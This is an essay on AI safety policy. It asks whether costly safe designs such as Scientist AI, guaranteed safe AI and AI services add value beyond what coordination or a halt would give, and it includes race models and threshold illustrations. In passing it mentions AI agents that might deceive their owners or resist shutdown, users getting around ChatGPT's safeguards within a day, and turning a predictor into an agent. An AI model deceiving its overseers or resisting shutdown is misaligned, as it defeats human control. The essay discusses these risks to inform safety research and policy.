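# Whether costly AI safety designs matter mainly where coordination already succeeds

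## What costly safety designs are and who could make developers use them

AI safety researchers have proposed several ways of building AI systems that would make people less likely to lose control of them. These systems would take longer to build, cost more to run, or do less, so few companies would choose such a design unless their competitors did too.

Suppose a company sells AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world with little supervision. A drug maker uses one to find a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The agent reads the literature, writes simulation code, orders samples from a supplier and has candidates ready within a week. The AI company could instead build a non-agentic system, which only answers, predicts or explains. It would estimate the probability that a given molecule blocks the protein, and the drug maker's chemists would do everything else. This design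 is attractive because a system without goals has no reason to deceive its owners or resist a shutdown. But the work that took the agent a week would take the chemists perhaps two months, and if a rival still sells agents, the drug maker will probably go to the rival.

The company would lose much less by building the safer system if every rival also had to give up agents. Research into such designs therefore looks most useful where someone can bind all the competitors. The obvious objection is that anyone who can do that could simply halt the dangerous development. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much developers would give up by using the designs and on who could make them do so.

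### Safety cost and its forms

The safety cost of a method is what a developer gives up in money, time or capability by using it. Much of the literature calls this the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, says the word "tax" can mislead because developers' time and lost performance count as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version, to the point where making the system safe destroys all its performance.

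Extra computing power is the easiest form to measure. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested a method in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early period of ChatGPT: count how much more computing the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better, the cost is 100%. (Four attempts on a tenth of the tasks come to 40% by Leike's reckoning, or 30% if one of the four replaces the attempt the model would have made anyway.)

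Safety designs can also delay a release. Leike reports that turning the raw GPT-3 model into an assistant took OpenAI about nine months, and later about three, once the company had code and data to reuse. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could still release first after a three-month delay, but a nine-month delay would put it three months behind.

Lost capability means tasks that the safer system cannot or will not do. Suppose an unrestricted model usefully answers 95 of every 100 customer questions, and a safer one declines ten of those 95 because its filter cannot distinguish them from dangerous questions. The safer model answers 85, and it would not answer the other ten with any amount of extra computing.

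The problem for the drug maker's chemists was the AI's lost autonomy. If an agent takes 200 steps in an hour, and a person must then spend a minute approving each step, the hour's work takes more than four hours. Leike's scheme has no separate category for lost autonomy, though it is the main cost of a non-agentic system.

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates value learning, which means training the most advanced models to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working. A safety method can even be worth more to a developer than it costs. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5 to 20% to the development cost of GPT-3. Yet human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with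 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison explains why developers took up this kind of training without being forced to.

A competitive method is a safety method that a developer can use without falling behind its rivals. A costly design is one that would put most developers at too great a disadvantage to accept unless their rivals used it too. Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily.

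### Three proposals

Scientist AI is a design for a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act and goals together. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and aims to leave out the goals. LawZero, the non-profit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to build the system, gives a simple example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns 0.05. Two features of the training should keep goals out. First, the developers train the model only to match a fixed body of data, and never reward it for what happens after someone reads its answer. Second, they record most human writing in that data as the fact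 that a particular person made a particular claim, so the model learns to explain what people say without learning to imitate them. The system also checks its answers before releasing them. In another LawZero example, a user enters a claim that certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The model estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds the estimate.

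Such a system keeps no memory between questions and carries out no plans, so people or other software must do both. Bengio and colleagues accept that training it fully could take a great deal of computing power, although approximations that need less are possible. They also accept that, as of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on narrow scientific theories, with networks far smaller than those of leading models. A user could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer, and feeding the results back in.

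LawZero was still building Scientist AI in late 2026. That summer, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proved that under certain assumptions training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. The paper sets out requirements for one stage, sorting raw text into facts and claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) described an organisation of about 40 people whose immediate aim was a guardrail, a checker that other companies could attach to their existing models to block harmful behaviour. One of LawZero's vice-presidents said that a wholly new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude would come "maybe at the end". Two months later, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.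 In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* also described a system that was still being built and would serve as a guardrail for others.

A company that adds Scientist AI as a guardrail keeps its agents. The main burden is extra computing power, perhaps a good deal of it, since Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A company that adopts the full design as its product gives up its agents. The guardrail is therefore the version that developers could most easily accept without being forced, and it is also the closest to use.

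Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, by a proof or at least by a bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give such assurance because testers can miss things, as when evaluators examined ChatGPT for months and users still got around its precautions within a day of its release. Building a guaranteed safe system takes a great deal of preparatory work, because somebody has to define harm formally and model every future effect that bears on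 it. A system whose effects nobody can model gets no guarantee, however useful it is. Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with ordinary ones. That is easier to believe of a system with a narrow job than of a general assistant, whose world model would have to cover the people it talks to.

The clearest sign of progress in this family as of 2026 comes from Scientist AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, counted Bengio's earlier work among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI. They asked for a bound on danger that holds relative to a model of the world, and the 2026 proof has roughly that form. But the proof concerns an unfinished system, and a developer could not yet use it to certify a product.

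Comprehensive AI services is the oldest of the three proposals, and it was at least as much a forecast as a design. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind with a single set of aims. His alternative is general intelligence made up of many services. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines a service as something that does a limited task with limited resources in limited time. Superhuman translation would count. The arrangement is safer because no single system pursues an open-ended goal, but it gives up the convenience of handing a whole project to one system, and someone has to connect the services.

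AI mostly did not develop as a collection of services. If it had, developers would have given up almost nothing for safety by following the proposal. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a friendly criticism written more than four years after the 2019 report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a retrospective after four years, keeps the central idea and applies it to systems composed of large language models. In 2026, a developer who wanted to follow the proposal would usually have to restrict a general model on purpose, so the design now requires a sacrifice that it once seemed to avoid.

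### Whether agents outcompete tools

A well-known argument holds that non-agentic designs will always be costly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that "tools", systems that only compute and leave all action to people, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. A person who has to approve and carry out every action slows the system down, as with the 200 steps above, so a firm gains commercially by removing the person. An agent should also become more intelligent than a system that takes whatever its makers supply, because it can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and where to use its computing power.

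The claim about learning is open to doubt, because training on fixed data may supply most of a modern model's intelligence, with agency as a fairly thin layer on top. Tools and agents would then specialise more than they competed. The commercial claim has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the drive towards agents to business sense and user demand. By June 2026 Canada's AI minister, whom Patriquin quotes, was speaking of leading laboratories deploying agentic systems worldwide. A company that gave up agents in 2026 would be withdrawing a product its customers already used.

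### Who could impose the cost

Coordination is any arrangement that makes rivals accept a restraint together. Developers do not always need it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes one approach to the alignment tax as finding ways to pay it. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, that can mean persuading individual developers to pay or helping them to coordinate.

A company acting alone can use its lead over the next developer to adopt a safer method. If it is six months ahead, it can spend three of those months on the method without anyone's consent. But the lead is a fixed amount of time, so if the method makes the product permanently worse, rivals will eventually catch up and the company will still have the handicap.

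An agreement between companies can work even for a safety design that permanently handicaps their products, provided that every important competitor joins. If the four leading developers agree to sell only non-agentic systems, none of them loses customers to the other three, but a fifth company that stays out may take customers from all four.

Under national law, the fifth company cannot opt out, and the government can back the rule with inspections and penalties. Leike similarly argued that companies under strong competition cannot afford large safety costs unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. But a national law binds only developers within its reach, which may not include a foreign rival.

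Agreements between states could close that gap. Bengio and colleagues describe the race as one between countries as well as companies. They wrote in 2025 that, in game-theoretic terms, global coordination is the only solution.

These levels differ in how many developers they cover, whereas coordination capacity refers to how strict a restraint the relevant actors can agree on and enforce. A treaty in which fifty states promise only to publish test results may require less coordination capacity than one country's law against selling AI agents.

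### Design mandates and halts

A design mandate is a rule that allows development only with a prescribed kind of system or method. For example, a law might let companies train models of any size as long as the models are non-agentic. A halt is a pause in development, or a cap on the computing power or capability of new systems. A law that banned all training runs above a certain size, no matter how safe the design, would be a halt.

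A single rule can be both a design mandate and a halt. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof above some threshold of risk or capability. Suppose a law banned training any model above the threshold unless the developer could prove that its yearly chance of causing a mass-casualty accident was below one in a million. This would be a design mandate, since it would tell developers what kind of system they may build. But if nobody could supply the proof when the law took effect, all training above the threshold would stop, and the law would work as a halt. If a laboratory later found a method that yields the proof, it could start training again without any change in the law. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.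 An 1875 law requiring proof that a bridge met the later standard would probably have stopped most bridge building until engineers had worked out the theory.

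## The objection that a regime able to impose a costly design could halt development instead

A government that makes every AI company give up agents has to find all the companies, inspect their work and punish any that cheat. With the same powers, it could order them to stop developing more advanced AI altogether. The objection to costly designs builds on this:

1. Without coordination, developers will not use a costly design.
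2. Coordination strong enough to impose a costly design could impose a halt instead.
3. A halt would remove the danger at least as well as the design would.
4. So a costly design adds little to safety, with or without coordination.

Companies could sell the drug maker either an agent or a non-agentic system. If nobody restrains them, they sell agents, and the non-agentic system goes unused. A treaty binding them all could require the non-agentic system, but it could just as well forbid any model more advanced than today's, and then nobody would need the non-agentic system to keep people safe.

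Defenders of research into costly designs can deny any of the premises. Some argue that a company with a comfortable lead will pay for some safety without any agreement, which contradicts premise 1. Others deny premise 2, arguing that states that would never agree to stop might still agree to require a safer design. Defenders can also deny premise 3 by arguing that a halt would work for a time but must eventually end, and that the danger will return unless somebody has a safer design by then.

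The objection works only if the states that would impose a costly design would be willing, as well as able, to halt AI development. A legislature with the power to ban cars may only ever pass a seat-belt law. Similarly, if states were able to halt AI development but refused to, a costly design might be the only protection they would accept.

The conclusion also covers only safety. A halt would deprive the drug maker of molecules a better model might have found, while a non-agentic system could keep finding them. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still want the design for its benefits.

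### Where the objection appears

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. It comes up mostly in online discussions of AI safety, where people tend to state one half or the other.

The more common half of the objection is that nobody will use the safer system. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) responds to people who thought researchers should not bother making safe oracles, systems that only answer questions, because oracles are uncompetitive. When Bengio (2023) proposed an early version of Scientist AI in *AI Scientists*, the person who reposted the essay on a forum recommended Gwern's argument about tools and agents as the best response. An exchange in *But do you really think we're going to stop with tool AI* goes further. One participant says that choosing not to build agents is a matter of coordination, which technical alignment work cannot settle, and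 another has yet to hear a workable idea for achieving that coordination.

The other half is that good enough coordination makes the technical work unnecessary. A participant in one forum debate argued that really competent global governance could, for as long as necessary, keep everyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The participant also argued that a complete technical solution would need little governance, so either would mostly be enough. This is close to premises 2 and 3 combined. Another participant replied that the world will probably get neither in near-perfect form, and will have to get by with badly organised international rules and barely adequate tool AI. If so, a costly design and weak coordination might succeed together even if each would fail alone.

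In *we're all in this together*, one writer calls a ban the best outcome that everyone can work towards. A commenter replies that developers could build controllable systems if they accepted architectural limits and some loss of performance.

Critics of Scientist AI more often doubt that it would be safe at all. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents. A forum reply to Bengio and colleagues similarly argues that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player, without any change to the program, as soon as somebody uses its ratings to choose moves. These critics think the design might fail even if everyone adopted it. The objection in the numbered argument is about when anyone would need the design, assuming it works.

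### Why developers in a race cut safety

Premise 1 follows partly from the meaning of "costly design", but it is less obvious why a developer that fears a disaster would refuse the safer design. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains this with a mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

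A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions, because the more capable team usually wins anyway.

Suppose *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither of two companies knows its own capability or the other's. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and there are no disasters, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one company lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins about 59.5% of the time and its AI avoids disaster in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival's falls to about 0.41, which gives the rival a reason to cut precautions too.

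The companies stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. A company that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but its AI would also fail more often, and its payoff would drop from 0.25 to about 0.24. Going up to 0.6 would also leave it with about 0.24. Neither company can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each now expects 0.25, half of what it expected when both were careful, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

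Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium by comparing what a team gains and loses from a very small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams take complete precautions.

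With *µ* still at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Companies | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The model supports premise 1 when there are many competitors, when they badly want to beat each other, or when taking risks gains them a lot. But in the model, two companies that are only moderately hostile to each other take complete precautions without any agreement.

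Knowing more about the competition can make a disaster more likely. If the two hostile companies each learn their own capability and the other's, the chance of a disaster rises from a half to two thirds. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.3. Even in a fierce race, a leader can take some precautions, though perhaps far fewer than a costly design would require.

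Real companies may cut safety less or more than the model predicts. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release one product after another. A company whose product causes an accident may lose customers before the next release, which gives it a reason to cut less. But the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous each cut is, and a real company that underestimates the danger will cut more than the formula predicts.

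The two hostile companies would both gain from a binding agreement to take complete precautions, since it would bring each back from 0.25 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with building trust and merging teams. But the companies in the model cannot choose to stop, so the model provides no evidence for premise 2.

### A strong and a weak version

The strong form of the objection is that costly designs have no value for safety, and the weak form is that they have less than they seem to. The difference depends on the fallback, meaning what people would do in a given situation if the costly design did not exist.

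Suppose the next decade could go a hundred ways. In sixty of them, nobody coordinates and developers ignore the design. In the other forty, states require the design and it prevents a disaster. But in thirty of those forty, the states would have halted development if they had had no safer design to require. The halt would also have prevented the disaster, at least while it lasted, so the design makes the difference in only ten of the forty.

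The strong version requires that number to be zero. A single realistic case in which states would require a safer design but refuse to halt development would refute it. The weak version requires only that the number be well below forty, so a defender of the research has to show that such cases are fairly common. That is much harder, and the weak version is the more serious challenge to anyone deciding what to work on.

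People who find the objection convincing can draw opposite lessons from it. Those most struck by developers' unwillingness to pay for safety may try to make it cheaper, while those who think coordination could halt development may work toward a halt.

### The lesson that safety should be cheap

Christiano has long argued that making AI safe should take few extra resources. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, he called competitiveness "a key desideratum" of his work. By his standard, the share of resources that goes into making AI systems safe should fall towards zero as the systems grow more powerful. A method that always doubles the computing bill would fail this test, however well it worked.

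Christiano's main reason is premise 1. If developers have to give up efficiency for safety, those who accept the most risk will tend to build the most efficient systems. Rules could prevent this, but he thinks they are hard to enforce even within one country. Internationally, a country that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less careful rival.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said the problem could get worse over time. Once people rely on AI for a great deal of work that nothing else does nearly as efficiently, they may have no good way to opt out, even if they are worried. He said opting out "might be a very hard coordination problem". After five years with agents, for instance, the drug maker might no longer employ enough chemists to go back to a system that only answers questions.

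His other reason is that nobody can predict very well how much developers would lose by adopting a costly design. If a design rules out some training technique, researchers can see the loss, but they cannot know whether the technique will turn out to be minor or essential. Comprehensive AI services, for example, seemed to require little sacrifice until foundation models arrived.

In *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano leaves room for coordination, including policy work that helps developers pay for safety, and he expects society to be willing to pay something. He thinks that coordination gets harder as the cost rises, and that researchers should make it as easy as they can.

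This supports premise 1 well but fits badly with premise 2. If coordination gets harder as the sacrifice grows, states should find it easier to make developers give up a fifth of their systems' performance than to make them give up all further progress. Anyone who accepts Christiano's view but still thinks that states able to impose a costly design could also halt development needs another reason to think halts are easy, such as that inspectors can check a halt more easily than a design.

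Bengio has also moved towards reducing the disadvantages of adopting his design. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he acknowledged the demand for agents with goals. He now plans to follow the guardrail with an agentic Scientist AI, which would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio expects the agent to have the same kind of guarantees as the predictor. If he is right, a company could adopt the design and still sell agents, which would remove the largest disadvantage of adopting it.

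That would make the technical problem harder, though. An agent searching for actions with high safety ratings may find ones the predictor has rated wrongly. Part of Bengio's answer is that the predictor also estimates how reliable each of its ratings is, so the system can reject actions with unreliable ratings.

Byrnes doubted that safe designs would remove the need for coordination, even if they sacrificed little performance. However good a safe system is, he argued, people will be tempted to try something more powerful and less safe. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them. He concluded that since people will have to rely on coordination at some point, they might as well do so at the stage of oracles. In a 2022 note, Byrnes said the essay has errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but its argument is still a good one against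 methods that restrict what an agent does. It has much less force against a method that fully meets Christiano's standard, because a developer would gain almost nothing by not using it. Christiano acknowledged that such a method may not exist.

### The lesson that governments should halt development

The best-known advocates of a halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI has drafted a treaty for an international halt.

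Their case begins with the difficulty of alignment. At the start of a long written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky called alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the work at some point.

Yudkowsky does not exempt non-agentic systems. Byrnes reports that in 2012, replying to GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky's writing on tool AI, he said nobody knew how to build and operate a safe oracle with general intelligence, any more than a safe agent. If that is still true, states could make every company switch to oracles and still have a disaster. A halt would then be much safer than the design, which is a stronger claim than premise 3.

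MIRI's pessimism is also about organisations. In his interview with AI Impacts, Christiano described its researchers as arguing that building AI properly is a good deal harder than building it at all, because it takes extra steps, large and chaotic organisations have to carry them out, and many developers will be attempting it at once. If ten companies have to follow a required design, and each independently has a 95% chance of getting it right, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time. A halt would also require the companies to comply, but none of them would have to get a difficult technical method right.

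Christiano was far more optimistic than MIRI about the technical problem. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it completely on paper in advance, and he believed MIRI's estimate was low but above zero. People who share his estimate have a reason to keep looking for methods that add little overhead, which people who share MIRI's have little reason to expect.

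But people who are pessimistic about alignment do not always prefer a halt. In the same interview, Christiano said that MIRI was more willing than he was to settle for an AI that does one thing. An interviewer gave the example of telling an AI to copy a strawberry without messing anything else up too badly. An AI limited to such a task would be an extremely costly design, since no company could sell it in competition with general systems. So in 2019, MIRI's pessimism made it more open to a costly design than Christiano was. Such pessimism becomes an argument for a halt if one also believes that nobody will get even a narrow system right in time.

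Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about whether people would stop development voluntarily. Christiano expected that if alignment were hopeless, the evidence would become clearer and more people would decide against building dangerous AI. By his account, MIRI thought the difficulty was already known and had seen that most people were not persuaded. If Christiano is right, research into costly designs could help bring about a halt even if it fails, because continuing is harder to defend once the most promising safer designs have been tried and have not worked.

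Premise 3 has weaknesses even for people who accept all of MIRI's views on alignment. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that governments could restrain AI by limiting access to chips, which come from a few places and are fairly easy to track, but warned that this could backfire. If hardware kept improving during a halt, the first developers to restart could advance very quickly. A badly drafted halt might also bind companies that openly say they are building AGI but miss less careful ones that describe the same work as building ordinary software tools.

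## The reply that requiring a safer design is easier to agree on than halting

Many supporters of costly designs reject premise 2, that states able to impose a safer design could halt development instead. They think a government gives up less by agreeing to a design mandate than by agreeing to halt. Bengio and colleagues hope that states may find it easier to agree on rules against the most acute risks if people can get many of AI's benefits safely.

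Under a mandate for non-agentic systems, the drug maker would have to do without an agent, but its system could improve every year, whereas a halt would leave it with the AI it already had. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives such lost benefits as the reason most proposals to limit AI development include an end to the agreement.

A mandate also lets AI companies keep developing new products, and some companies would profit from it. A firm that specialises in non-agentic systems would win customers from sellers of agents, so it has a reason to lobby for the mandate and to report rivals that violate it. A halt would benefit some companies too, mainly the one with the best model when development stopped, but every company that hoped to overtake it would object.

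Under a mandate, governments that fear falling behind could still compete to build the best systems of the permitted kind, whereas a halt would require them to give up more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

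How much easier a design mandate would be to agree on than a halt depends on what a government wants from AI. A government that mostly wants better medicine and science could get much of that from a non-agentic system. But one that wants software to break into enemy networks without human help might resist a ban on agents as strongly as a halt, because the ban would forbid that software.

### A threshold for each restraint

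Suppose coordination capacity runs from 0 (no restraint is possible) to 100 (any restraint is). A design mandate requires a capacity of at least *M*, and a halt requires at least *H*. Each threshold is the sum of political difficulty (how much the parties give up and how hard opponents fight) and verification difficulty (how much inspection it takes to show that everyone is complying).

In this illustration, the halt is twice as politically difficult as the mandate but easier to verify. Inspectors mostly have to look for large training runs to check a halt, but to check a mandate they also have to find out what kind of system each run is producing.

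| Restraint | Political cost | Verification cost | Capacity needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Design mandate | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Halt | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Design mandate that is harder to verify | 30 | 45 | 75 |

With the figures in the first two rows, states with a capacity below 55 can impose neither the mandate nor a halt. Between 55 and 70 they can impose only the mandate, and the costly design matters most in this range because without it they would have nothing to require. At 70 or above they could also impose a halt, so the objection applies. If capacity is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, states can impose a mandate in 45 futures out of 100, and in 15 of those 45 they cannot impose a halt.

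The gap disappears if the difficulty of verifying the mandate is 45. *M* is then 75, so any states that could impose the mandate could also impose a halt, as premise 2 says. Between 70 and 75, they could impose only the halt. In general, *M* is below *H* only if the mandate's political advantage over a halt is larger than its added verification difficulty. Here the mandate is 30 points easier politically, so it must be less than 30 points harder to verify.

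The two costs are interchangeable in the model, but sometimes they are not in practice. A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres even if it strongly supports the rule they would be checking.

How fast capacity grows also matters. If it rises slowly, it will stay between 55 and 70 for some time, and inspections under a mandate might build the trust states need for stricter rules. If a terrible accident raised it from 40 to 90 in a month, states could go straight to a halt.

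### Proposals to permit tools and forbid AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants to prevent only that combination. Companies could still sell self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and very capable question-answering systems, which can be general but passive.

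Aguirre would enforce this partly through liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could show carelessness, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive would be exempt from these harsher rules. Companies would then have a financial reason to choose a non-agentic system over an agent.

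He would also cap the computing any AI system could use at 10²⁷ operations in total, which was more than any system had used by March 2025, and at 10²⁰ operations a second.

Aguirre says these limits need less international cooperation than people might think, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips and governments could enforce the caps through those companies. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would put all frontier development under a single international body, but says it would take "even more political will and coordination" than his own. This supports defenders of costly designs, whose argument requires the more permissive plan to need less coordination. But it is one advocate's judgement, and *A Narrow Path* is not a complete halt.

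His argument about enforcement also supports the mandate less than it seems to. Monitoring chips can show how much computing a developer used, but showing whether the result is an agent takes much more. The caps on computing, which are a kind of halt, are therefore the part of the plan that is easy to verify.

Aguirre expects AI tools to remain "an enormous industry". He is baffled that venture capitalists would want AGI, which he thinks would wipe out the start-ups they invest in. He also argues that caps would make it more practical to combine many smaller components, much as Drexler proposed, because developers could no longer rely on ever larger single models.

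Some of this evidence supports a halt equally well. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody trained anything bigger. If so, a halt to training larger models would still leave decades of benefits.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes a similar division in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This includes some systems that act by themselves, such as self-driving cars, because people can still control them. Countries would go "full steam ahead" with tools that meet national safety standards. AGI would stay off the market, like a drug without approval, until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. Tegmark compares this guarantee with the requirement that a nuclear reactor's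 meltdown risk be below 0.0001% a year. Companies that want to sell AGI would then have a strong incentive to work out how to control it.

Tegmark expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. Once the United States and China had each adopted them, they would have reasons to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him saying that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build AGI that would take away its power. If he is right, a mandate could begin with very little coordination. But a government that thinks it can control AGI has an incentive to build it, and so does one that fears a rival's permanent dominance more than losing control. A commenter on the essay called the relative size of those two fears a crux.

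Bengio's proposals have been closer to a pure design mandate. In 2023, he suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers could prove them safe, while allowing systems that only produce theories. He warned that this would probably require more coordination than international politics was used to, which in the model's terms means admitting that *M* might be high. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, proposed forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

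By 2026, he was arguing that technical work could lower it. He told 80,000 Hours that if researchers could demonstrate AI that is safe, capable and competitive, governments would find it easier to require developers to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe. Many governments now think about AI mainly as economic competition, he said, and a safe system that performs well would show them that they don't have to choose between safety and competitiveness. He would like a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, to develop such systems under a treaty with verification. Safer technology might also give countries other than the United States and China something to bargain with.

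This makes a mandate more realistic, but mostly because developers would give up less by adopting the design. Bengio doubts that Scientist AI will be less capable than ordinary models. If he is right, developers might need little pressure to adopt it. The argument that states could mandate a safer design even when they could not impose a halt matters most for designs whose drawbacks are too large for a company to accept alone but not so large that governments refuse to require them.

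Public opinion does not yet show whether a safer-design mandate would be easier to agree on than a halt. In a February 2026 poll published with the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely US voters supported human oversight of AI. The institute campaigns for such oversight, so the figure warrants some caution. Even if the figure is accurate, a voter who wants human oversight might support a mandate, a halt or both.

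### The temptation to cheat

States also have to keep an agreement after signing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the common criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because a state could gain so much by breaking them.

A state gains less by breaking a mandate for a safer design than by breaking a halt. Suppose unrestricted AI is worth 100 to a state, the mandated design is worth 60, and a halt leaves it with nothing. The state would gain 40 by breaking the mandate and 100 by breaking the halt.

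Fear of a disaster weakens the temptation to break either rule, but it takes less fear to remove the temptation to break a mandate. If a disaster is worth −100 and unrestricted AI causes one with probability *q*, unrestricted AI has an expected value of 100 − 200*q*. The state then prefers the mandated design if it thinks *q* is above 20%, but prefers a halt only if it thinks *q* is above 50%. A state whose estimate falls between those figures might willingly keep to a mandate but still want to break a halt. This supports Tegmark's argument from self-interest, provided the state expects its rivals to hold back too. If it thinks a rival will build AGI anyway, its own restraint may not prevent the disaster.

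Suppose the government ignores the risk of disaster, and only punishment can deter it from cheating. If the other states catch it in time, they cut off its chips, so its AI is worth nothing, and impose sanctions that subtract another 50. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 100 − 150*p*. Complying with the mandate is worth 60, so *p* must be above about 27% to deter cheating. Complying with the halt is worth nothing, so *p* must be above about 67%. A mandate can therefore work with less reliable inspections than a halt, though it may also be harder to inspect.

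However, the development that a safer-design mandate permits can shorten breakout time. Companies keep training larger models and building data centres, and a state that decides to cheat can use them. It may only have to turn a non-agentic system into an agent. Aguirre concedes that developers may find it hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Under a halt, the same state would have to start from older models and carry out a large training run in secret.

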